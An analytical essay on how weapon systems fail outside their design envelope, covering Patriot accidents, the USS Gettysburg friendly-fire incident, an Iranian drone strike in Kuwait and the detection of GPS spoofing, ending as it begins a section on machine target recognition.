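The battery is three engagements short as soon as the second group appears, before anything has leaked through. A commander who watched only the results would see a perfect record until the end of the table. The aircraft formula would not have helped much either, because it gives 1 − 10/16 = 0.375, which is outside the 0.25 buffer. An actuator recovers its reserve when a gust passes, but a launcher doesn't get its interceptors back until someone reloads it, so it is more useful to compare the remaining stock with the targets still to come.

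The crew can do something similar to graceful command degradation by accepting a lower chance of destroying each target they fire at. Suppose they have six interceptors left and face six targets. Each interceptor has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, so two fired at the same target have a 96 per cent chance of destroying it. Firing two at each of three targets uses all six interceptors and lets about 3.1 targets through on average. Firing one at each of the six also uses them all, but lets through an average of only 1.2.

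The crew could have saved more interceptors by starting earlier. If they had fired one interceptor at each of the first five targets and a second only after a miss, they would have kept the 96 per cent chance but used six interceptors on average instead of ten. The ten interceptors left would probably have been enough for the next six targets, which would need about seven. This tactic takes longer, though, because the crew have to see the result of the first shot before firing again.

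Time is therefore a reserve too. A drone that leaves the air route 30 kilometres away arrives in 120 seconds. If the crew need 15 seconds to check it by telephone and 45 to launch and intercept, they have 60 seconds to spare. If four other aircraft are ahead of it in the queue, checking them uses up those 60 seconds.

*Tracking channels* limit how many targets the radar can guide interceptors to at once. If the battery has four channels and is using three, a quarter of the channels remain. That is less than the 37.5 per cent of interceptors remaining, but a channel becomes free as soon as an engagement ends. The engineers' rule of watching the smallest reserve works for similar actuators, but following it here would mean watching the channels while the interceptors ran out.

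*Navigation certainty* matters for a missile or drone that has to find its own way. If it can tolerate a position error of 50 metres and estimates its error at 10 metres, its reserve is 0.8. If jamming then cuts off its satellite signals and the estimated error grows by 5 metres a minute, the estimate will reach the limit in eight minutes, which may be long enough to finish the task or turn back.

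### Failures that use up no reserve

All of these measures could be in place on the night of the first drone raid and still give no warning. The computer labels the drones as airliners, so the battery doesn't fire and still has 16 interceptors and four free channels. Its reserve is large because it isn't responding, as with the autopilot that failed in the first experiment. But the researchers could see how far that autopilot was from its target, while the battery shows no such error until the drones leave the route and dive.

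Even accurate measurements of reserve can miss other failures, because they measure how much the system can still do, not whether its information about the world is correct. A spoofed navigation signal can leave the estimated error at 10 metres, and the reserve at 0.8, while the missile is kilometres off course. If the computer mistakes an airliner for a cruise missile, the battery uses two interceptors, the same number as in a successful engagement.

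Measuring performance under increasing stress doesn't entirely solve this problem. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), a paper on AI agents with bodies, such as robots, uses the highest stress at which an agent still performs acceptably as its indicator of graceful extensibility. Testers could find part of the battery's boundary in advance by sending larger and larger raids until targets got through. By Woods's definitions, though, they would be measuring robustness to a kind of stress they had already thought of. A single drone that flies like an airliner can get through, and trials that only increase the size of the raid wouldn't reveal this.

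Only the crew's reserve might shrink during such a raid, and only if they doubt the labels enough to start calling air-traffic control.

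## Weapon systems that failed outside their design envelope

Real weapons have failed as the invented battery did, with capacity to spare but wrong information about what was in the air. The best-documented cases involve the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers. For each accident, one can ask what the designers assumed, what broke the assumption, what the crew could see, and whether anything showed that the system was losing its ability to cope. If another competent crew with the same equipment and information would probably have failed too, brittleness explains the accident better than the crew's skill does.

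### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

Engineers designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the Army put batteries in fixed positions and left them running for days, and the Scuds they faced flew at about 3,750 miles an hour.

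The computer counted time in tenths of a second from start-up. To predict where a missile would go, it converted that count into seconds by multiplying by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only an approximation. The errors that GAO lists match a stored value that was too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million, so the converted time was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds behind.

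The radar first searched its whole beam. If it detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to calculate the *range gate*, the area where the object should appear next. The system then processed only signals from inside the gate, and finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. An error in the time moved the gate away from the missile. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours.

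| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Margin left before the system loses the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 95% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 0% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 0% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 0% |

The first three columns are from GAO, and the last follows from the 20-hour limit. The shifts imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, faster than GAO's figure for a Scud of 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second). At GAO's speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

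Inside the design envelope, the same flaw was harmless. If a battery had run for four hours and was tracking an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour, the gate would have been off by about 9 metres. The error is proportional to both target speed and running time, so it was 75 times larger for a target three times as fast and a battery that had run 25 times as long.

The system filtered out everything outside the misplaced gate, so a Scud there produced no track for the operators to engage. GAO does not describe the battery's screens that night, but the operators would have had no obvious way to tell a misplaced gate from an empty sky.

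The system gave no warning as it lost margin, but the loss was easy to measure. The margin fell by 5 percentage points an hour, so an alert set at 30 per cent would have sounded after 14 hours, leaving six hours to act. Rebooting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. Any crew that didn't know about the drift would have failed in the same way, which makes Dhahran strong evidence for brittleness as an explanation. However, some people did know about the drift.

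### The Israeli recordings

Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had decided against it because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. On 11 February, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February. GAO counts six software changes during the conflict, as the Army learned to use the Patriot against a missile it had never fought before.

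Of these cases, this one comes closest to a success. The Israeli users found a mismatch that the designers had missed and reported it to people who could change the machine, and they changed it in five days. This fits Woods's claim that one unit can increase another's capacity. But GAO doesn't report whether the Israeli crews began restarting their computers, or whether they intercepted more Scuds afterwards. The case is therefore better evidence that users can notice a mismatch than that they can then extend what a system can do.

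The corrected software had to be transported by air and ground in wartime, and it reached the battery at Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. The Project Office could instead have sent a message telling crews to restart the system every eight hours, which would have taken each battery less than five minutes a day. If the gate shifts by 20 per cent in eight hours, it shifts by 50 per cent in 20 hours, but officials never did that calculation because they assumed that American crews did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long.

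So the officials' model of how crews used the machine was also wrong. Poor communication reasonably explains why the deaths happened that day, after the fault had been discovered, but it doesn't explain why the battery couldn't track the Scud.

### The British Tornado, 2003

On 23 March 2003, local time, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings.

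The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the designers had based them on the many types available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards the base. One criterion was the lack of a reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. That criterion is useful only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply.

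The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The battery could also have queried the aircraft in a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. This arrangement may have made the codes harder to obtain, and it left the crew without the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

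Neither crew had any sign of the fault. The Tornado's navigator had checked the IFF switches, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent a query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The board mentions no on-screen indication of how uncertain the label was. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

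John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot, makes a deeper criticism, reported by the defence news site Breaking Defense. He says much of the Patriot's software came from Safeguard, an earlier programme to intercept nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost everything on a Safeguard radar would have been hostile, and letting one missile through could have killed millions. The Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, but its software remained biased towards shooting.

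The two accounts differ on who fired. Breaking Defense says that Patriots were then in an automatic mode, in which they fired unless a person intervened, whereas the board says that the crew launched the missile. The board had witness statements from both countries, so its version is probably more reliable. Either version is consistent with Hawley's main argument that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew will approve whatever the system recommends.

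Training is therefore a serious rival explanation. The board found that the crew were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. FlightGlobal calls them newly trained, and reports that US Central Command found they had followed existing procedures and acted in what they perceived as self-defence. More practice at spotting false alarms might have led them to wait, but a crew following the rules then in force, with the same symbol and no IFF response, would probably have fired. The board lists eight contributory factors without ranking them, but the broad criteria and missing information seem to explain more than any lack of skill.

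### The US Navy F/A-18, 2003

In early April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Register (2004) reports that he was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Army had by then changed its procedures to avoid repeating the Tornado accident. According to Breaking Defense, it left the computers in automatic mode so they would keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire.

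This safeguard worked only if nobody took the launchers off standby without intending to shoot. Then a sensor fault produced a false track of an incoming Scud. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the crews to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare. Switching the launchers to ready reconnected them to a computer still in automatic mode, and the computer sent the command to fire.

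The soldiers could see a track that looked like a Scud. They apparently did not understand that only standby was preventing automatic fire. An order that sounded like a precaution took the battery off standby and immediately removed its ability to hold fire.

Ignorance of the software explains more here than in the Tornado case, since an officer who understood the two settings would presumably have changed the computer's mode first. Even so, the equipment produced the false track, and the setup had no step between making a launcher ready and firing it. Without the standby order the computer might have fired sooner, so the order itself was not the problem. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, two of which destroyed allied aircraft. Two losses under different firing procedures suggest that the system contributed to both, although two cases are too few to support much more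 than that.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those that Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the carrier's group.

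The Gettysburg could identify aircraft through IFF; Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions; and Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which pools radar data from several units. Such a design relies on the other sources to compensate when one fails. Several were impaired at once that night, according to Air Force Times (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length.

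| Source of information | What had gone wrong | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and replies that did not match CEC tracks | Several operators had seen faults, but those on duty did not know that IFF was failing |
| Link 16 | Repeated outages over several weeks, one of about three hours that evening | Operators had seen outages, but the crew believed the link was working properly |
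| Ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the firing | The ship had reduced the coverage itself |
| Radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar | The published accounts do not say |

CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power think tank, writes that the Gettysburg already had known problems with IFF, CEC and Link 16 when it deployed. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault between IFF and other systems affected ships throughout the fleet. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over at a change of shift on the Gettysburg did not know about the IFF fault and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts.

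The label "unknown" was accurate, but how likely an unknown contact is to be hostile depends on whether IFF is working. In an invented example, 900 friendly aircraft and 100 enemy missiles approach a ship over a campaign. If IFF is working and misses only one friendly reply in 100, nine aircraft and 100 missiles appear as unknown, so 92 per cent of unknown contacts are missiles. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, 450 aircraft and 100 missiles appear as unknown, and only 18 per cent are missiles. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who didn't know about the fault would be far too confident that an unknown contact was hostile.

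Over those weeks the ship became less able to tell friend from enemy, in a way that resembles decompensation. As long as other sources filled the gaps, the ship appeared to be coping. The people who operated the equipment noticed most of the individual faults, but nobody with authority added up the losses, and those who decided to shoot were largely unaware of them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, said he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

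U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) instead attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak "forceful backup" on the cruiser (subordinates did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough) and poor cohesion in the group. Considerable evidence supports this explanation. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen. Its operators thought all friendly aircraft had landed. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without the watch officer ordering a halt.

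The investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they considered wrong given everything known aboard his ship. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). But nobody had told the operators which equipment to distrust, which makes that criticism hard to apply to them.

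Even so, the human explanation is stronger here than in the Patriot cases. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and the IFF software fault was widespread. If that fault were enough to cause a shootdown, there would probably have been more of them. The Gettysburg may have had an unusual number of faults at once, but other evidence the crew had pointed to friendly aircraft, and a team that knew the flight plan might well have used it. The equipment faults explain why the jets appeared as unknown contacts, but the crew's decision to shoot had more to do with training, planning and command.

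### Port Shuaiba, 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. The Army's investigation became public in December. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Straits Times, says that neither radar nor any other defence detected the drone and that no alarm sounded.

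KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports that planners moved troops to a commercial port partly because they assumed Iran was unlikely to attack one. The drone may also have been unfamiliar. A person who knew the findings told The Washington Post that it was a jet-powered version of Iran's Shahed drone and dived vertically onto the building, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026).

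The soldiers had been in bunkers since a 7 a.m. alarm. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone struck about 20 minutes later. Their only warning was a strange sound that some of them heard for roughly ten seconds beforehand. If the all-clear depended on the radar picture, it repeated the error at Dhahran, where the lack of detections made it look as if no missiles were coming.

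It is much less certain that this was a brittle failure. The Army says that all its sites in Kuwait had layered defences against ballistic missiles and drones. If that was true of the port, a sensor network that worked against most drones missed one with a new engine and a new angle of attack, which would be a clear example of a system passing its boundary. But Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* reports that, according to officers who spoke to the Associated Press, two generals carried out the plan to use the port knowing that it lacked defences against drones. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the Associated Press's reporting, adds that the only American air defence there was a Patriot poorly suited to shooting down drones.

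If the officers are right, the commanders' decision explains the deaths better than brittleness does, because nobody had provided equipment that could be expected to stop such a drone. Military briefers told the families that the drone's technology was "undetectable" at the time, which also makes the commanders look less responsible. Many of the nearly 400 pages in the Army's report are heavily redacted, and the published findings don't explain why the sensors missed the drone.

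The next morning, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A pilot's mistake would call for a different explanation from a battery's classification error. Central Command had said only that the cause was under investigation.

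## Spoofed navigation signals

In most of those accidents, the crews had wrong or missing information because of a fault or poor communication. With satellite navigation, an opponent can supply wrong information on purpose. A receiver calculates its position by timing radio signals from at least four satellites in the American Global Positioning System (GPS) or a similar network. The satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, so their signals are very weak when they arrive, and a transmitter on the ground can overpower them.

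Such a transmitter can either spoof the signals with false ones or jam them. In ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology compares jamming to "shouting over the real signal".

### Why jamming is easier to notice

A jammed receiver stops producing a position, which the navigation system can detect immediately. The system then switches to another mode, such as inertial navigation, according to *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025). GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar networks. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, from which a computer calculates how far the vehicle has moved since its last known position. Small errors add up at a roughly known rate, so the system can display a growing estimate of its error. This resembles visible decompensation,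 since an operator can watch the margin shrink.

A spoofed receiver continues to produce positions, and they may look as precise as before. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues write in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) that spoofing "preserves apparent functionality". Nothing prompts the system to switch modes, and its estimated error doesn't grow.

Even the loss of a navigation signal can go unnoticed if a drone has no radio link to its operator, because nobody sees the warning. But crude spoofing can be obvious, for instance when it places a ship several kilometres inland.

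### The innovation test

Navigation systems commonly combine satellite and inertial data in a *Kalman filter*. The filter predicts the vehicle's position from its earlier position and measured motion, then corrects the prediction with the satellite measurement. The gap between the measured and predicted positions is called the *innovation*.

Some gap is normal because both figures contain errors. Suppose that, along one direction, the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 metres and the satellite measurement one of 4 metres. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 9 + 16 = 25, so the innovation has a standard deviation of 5 metres. The consistency test squares the innovation and divides it by this expected variance:

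q = (measured position − predicted position)² / expected variance.

A gap of 12 metres gives q = 144/25 = 5.76. When the sensors behave as modelled, q stays below 3.84 in 95 per cent of cases, so the filter flags this measurement as suspicious. A gap of 5 metres gives q = 1 and passes. The filter then moves its estimate towards the measurement by 9/25 of the gap, or 1.8 metres, because it gives more weight to the source with the smaller variance.

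The filter also lowers the standard deviation of its estimate from 3 metres to 2.4. That calculation uses only the assumed variances, so the standard deviation falls by the same amount whether the measurement is true or false.

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed spoofing. At 3.84, one genuine measurement in 20 fails, which means 180 false alarms an hour at one test a second. To get about one a day, an engineer would have to raise the threshold to roughly 19, but then only a gap of about 22 metres or more would raise an alarm, and the 12-metre gap would go undetected.

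Even that calculation assumes that successive errors are independent, but they are often correlated. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) proposes a way to set the false-alarm probability when they are. The innovation can also rise without spoofing. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that researchers tried on three smartphones. Its innovations grew during spoofing, but also where signals were weak or reflected off nearby surfaces.

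### Why a consistent false signal passes

The test compares the reported position with the predicted one and does not use the vehicle's true position, so a false position close to the prediction produces a small innovation. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), which applies such a test to a drone, interprets a pass as insufficient evidence of an attack, which is much weaker than evidence that there is no attack.

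Each position the filter accepts also influences the next prediction, so the prediction and the measurement can eventually be wrong together. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, described a related problem to a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in July 2012. Aircraft and ships use GPS to estimate the slowly changing biases in their inertial sensors, so a false position can corrupt the correction the computer applies to an accelerometer, even though a radio signal can't affect the accelerometer itself. Humphreys warned that both the autopilot and the pilots might fail to detect an error that built up gradually.

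### What each defence adds

*Receiver integrity monitoring* uses signals from more than the four satellites needed for a position. A fifth lets the receiver detect that one signal is inconsistent with the rest, and a sixth usually lets it identify which. One version compares the position from all the satellites with positions from subsets of them. Monitoring works well against a single faulty satellite but does little against spoofing because, as Humphreys told the subcommittee, the false signals are consistent with one another, so there is no outlier to reject.

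*Directional antennas* help show where signals come from. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, whereas spoofed signals from a single transmitter all come from one direction. An antenna with several elements can detect this difference and can also reduce its sensitivity towards a jammer. Humphreys's House testimony describes a Cornell University method that looks for similar evidence with one antenna. In early results from a single US test range, the method detected every spoofing trial in which researchers used it, with no false alarms.

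*Authenticated signals* carry a cryptographic mark that a forger can't easily produce. Military GPS signals have long been encrypted, but civil ones were open in 2012, and Humphreys compared them to Monopoly money. Europe's Galileo network has since begun to authenticate data in its open civil signal. If a receiver rejects everything without a valid mark, a spoofer may still deprive it of a position, but the failure is as visible as jamming. Humphreys cautioned that authenticating a navigation signal is less secure than authenticating a message on the internet, and can only make forgery less likely.

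*Terrain or visual matching* compares the ground below with a stored map, using a radar, camera or laser scanner. Spoofed navigation signals don't change the terrain being measured. But there is little to match at sea, fog obscures a camera's view, maps go out of date, and an opponent may be able to deceive image recognition as well.

Engineers can combine these methods. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) describes a system that uses GPS signals authenticated only at intervals. Between authentications, the system checks GPS against laser scans of its surroundings. If it detects spoofing, it stops using GPS and recalculates its recent positions from the scans alone, which removes false data it had already accepted.

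*Accumulating tests* check for small discrepancies that persist. In the example above, a constant gap of 6 metres gives q = 36/25 = 1.44 and passes every time. The average of four independent gaps has a standard deviation of only 2.5 metres, so an average gap of 6 metres gives q = 36/6.25 = 5.76 and fails. An accumulating test can still miss a false signal if the filter follows the signal closely enough to keep the gaps near zero.

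Accumulating enough evidence to detect spoofing also takes time. According to *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022), one earlier method needed 15 seconds to detect a "fairly obvious" attack in which the position drifted by 5 metres a second, so the error had reached 75 metres by the time of the alarm. Another method, for ground vehicles with cheap inertial sensors, took three minutes. Such delays might be acceptable for a ship, but a missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover 3.75 kilometres in 15 seconds and 45 kilometres in three minutes.

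### Independence and number

Humphreys recommended receivers that use GPS, Galileo and the Russian GLONASS network together because deceiving several networks at once is harder, but he called the improvement "one of degree, not of kind". The additional signals also come by radio from satellites and may be no better protected.

Suppose, for illustration, that each navigation source has a 10 per cent chance of being false on a given mission. If three sources fail independently, the chance that all three are false is 0.1 per cent. If the three are satellite networks that one transmitter always falsifies together, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for one network. With one satellite network and an independent terrain match, the chance that both are false is 1 per cent, so two independent sources are safer than three that share a weakness.

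Adding dependent sources can even increase the error. If all three satellite networks place a missile 600 metres east of its true position and the terrain match is correct, a majority vote selects the false position, and a simple average is still 450 metres off. A designer who wanted a meaningful vote would count the three networks as one source.

### New Mexico in 2012 and Iran in 2011

In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, Todd Humphreys and his students at UT Austin tested whether they could take control of a civil drone by spoofing its GPS signals. They used their own $80,000 helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. While the drone hovered at 50 feet, false signals sent from about 600 metres away indicated that it was rising, so its flight controller made it descend. A safety pilot took over at about 10 feet. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’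 Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration of its kind.

The drone had receiver integrity monitoring, an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors, all feeding either a Kalman filter or the GPS receiver. In principle the altimeter could have contradicted the false climb, but an independent sensor offers little protection unless the software gives its readings enough weight and treats a conflict as a warning. Humphreys thought the drone's navigation was representative of that in much larger commercial drones, but the test involved open civil signals, so it can't show how a military receiver would have behaved.

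The demonstration attracted attention partly because of an earlier case that is still disputed. In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer claimed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* that specialists had jammed the drone's communications and falsified its GPS position, so that it landed in Iran as though it were landing at its base in Afghanistan.

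Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that American officials and engineers considered a navigation fault the probable cause. A senior American official told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Others objected that the drone navigated mainly by inertial sensors. But when Inside GNSS later covered the White Sands test, neither the CIA, which had operated the drone, nor the Department of Defense had explained the loss.

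Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version, and more than one cause could explain the intact airframe. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* nevertheless lists the case as a successful deception. UT Austin's statement says more cautiously that the fear of spoofing was "underscored — but not proven" by the incident. The White Sands test shows that spoofing a drone is possible, which makes the Iranian account more plausible but does not confirm it.

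### Interference with aircraft and ships

There is much better evidence of how common GPS interference has become. According to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*, governments in the region reported that interference affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, and 27.4 per cent of flights in April. It has continued since. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio in Finland, then landed on time from another direction. A Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for the wave over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off.

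These disruptions have caused surprisingly little harm to airliners. In ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*, Estonian officials explain that aircraft have other navigation systems that work without GPS. ERR's *GPS-i häireid on tulnud aina juurde, kuid lennuohutus siiani ei kannata* reports that controllers locate aircraft by radar and by comparing when an aircraft's transmissions reach several ground stations. The interference affects neither method, so controllers can direct a pilot who doubts the aircraft's position.

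Ships have fewer alternatives to GPS, as a Lithuanian security official points out in Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi*. The newspaper reports that jamming in the Gulf of Gdańsk lasted up to 20 hours at a time and that several German warships briefly lost GPS during an exercise there.

Counts of affected aircraft, however, are a poor guide to successful spoofing because they depend on a person or system detecting the interference. Raymaker and colleagues instead looked for spoofing from outside the vehicle, using the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's next position, assuming constant speed and heading. They flagged positions more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, positions on land and speeds above 60 knots, then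 looked for places where many ships showed such anomalies together.

Researchers found 31 persistent interference hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. They detected one in the Red Sea near Sudan in January 2025. That May, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground at the same location after a spoofing incident and was stuck for more than five weeks. They detected another in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war brought wider interference to the Persian Gulf.

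Correlated errors weaken a vote among satellite networks, but they helped Raymaker and colleagues detect spoofing. When a transmitter deceives every receiver in an area, a crew can't find the error by comparing its position with those of nearby receivers, but someone who sees the reported positions of dozens of ships jump at once can infer a common cause. Because of its 5-kilometre threshold, the study provides little evidence about smaller displacements, which would be enough to make a weapon miss.

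Many of the civilians affected are probably not the intended targets. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) describes them as caught in the crossfire of electronic warfare near conflict zones.

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland

Weapons are the intended targets of spoofing in Russia's north-west, where Ukraine has been attacking ports and oil facilities with long-range drones. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that within about 48 hours in March 2026, one drone hit the chimney of an Estonian power station, another exploded in Latvia, and a third crashed in Lithuania. Officials and analysts named Russian jamming and spoofing as a likely cause. The drones were also flying up to 1,000 kilometres, far enough for minor navigation errors to become large ones.

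In May a Ukrainian official blamed Russian spoofing for further stray drones (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine's foreign ministry told The Kyiv Independent that Russia was redirecting the drones on purpose (*How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*). The published evidence doesn't settle whether it was. Jamming to protect a port could also send a drone across a nearby border, and Western officials described the March incidents as accidents. In November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

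The known strays are a tiny share of the drones Ukraine has launched. UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, citing The Times, reports that electronic warfare may have diverted about ten or more drones into neighbouring countries since March. Finland's armed forces estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week in late March, according to Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. Ten drones would be 0.4 per cent of that one week's total.

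That percentage leaves out drones that crashed in Russia, fell into the sea or missed their targets by a few hundred metres, so it doesn't measure how well the interference works. Measuring that would require comparing hit rates with and without it, and separating the effect of interference from the effects of guns, missiles and ordinary faults.

### What a weapon can show its operator

When independent navigation sources disagree, a weapon with a working link can show the operator how far apart they are and whether the gap is larger than normal error would explain. *Probabilistic detection of GNSS spoofing using opportunistic information* (2023) describes a detector that gives a likelihood of attack between 0 and 1 and an alternative position. This is more useful than an alarm alone because the operator can see how likely an attack is and where the weapon may really be. The right response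 depends on the time left and the available fallbacks.

| Situation | What the display can show | What remains hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jamming | No satellite position, and an estimated error that grows | The exact position |
| False satellite signals and a correct terrain match | Two positions 600 metres apart | Which position is correct |
| False satellite signals and no terrain match | A normal position, and the time since the last match | The false signals |
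| False satellite signals and a terrain match with the same error | A normal position that seems to have independent support | The error in both sources |

In the third situation, a display can still show how much the weapon depends on the satellites. The earlier missile had a 50-metre limit, an estimated error of 10 metres and a drift of 5 metres a minute without satellite signals. Four minutes after its last terrain match, the display could give two reserves: 0.8 if the signals are genuine and 0.4 if they are not. After eight minutes the second figure would be zero, although no test had detected anything wrong. Even the second figure would be too high if false signals had already corrupted the correction for the inertial sensors.

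No display on the weapon can reveal the fourth situation, because the computer has no correct measurement to compare with the false ones. Someone outside the weapon may have one. Latvian radar detected the drone that exploded there in March about ten minutes before impact, but Latvia could not control its course.

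## New tactics and unfamiliar scenes in machine target recognition

A weapon can also fail without any false signal, because the scene its camera or radar captures differs from the examples its engineers used to develop it. Much target recognition now relies on a *learned classifier*, a neural network that engineers adjust on thousands of labelled examples until it classifies most of them correctly. The classifier gives each answer a confidence score, which, like the estimated error of a spoofed navigation system, can look reassuring when the answer is wrong.

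### From an image to a class and a score

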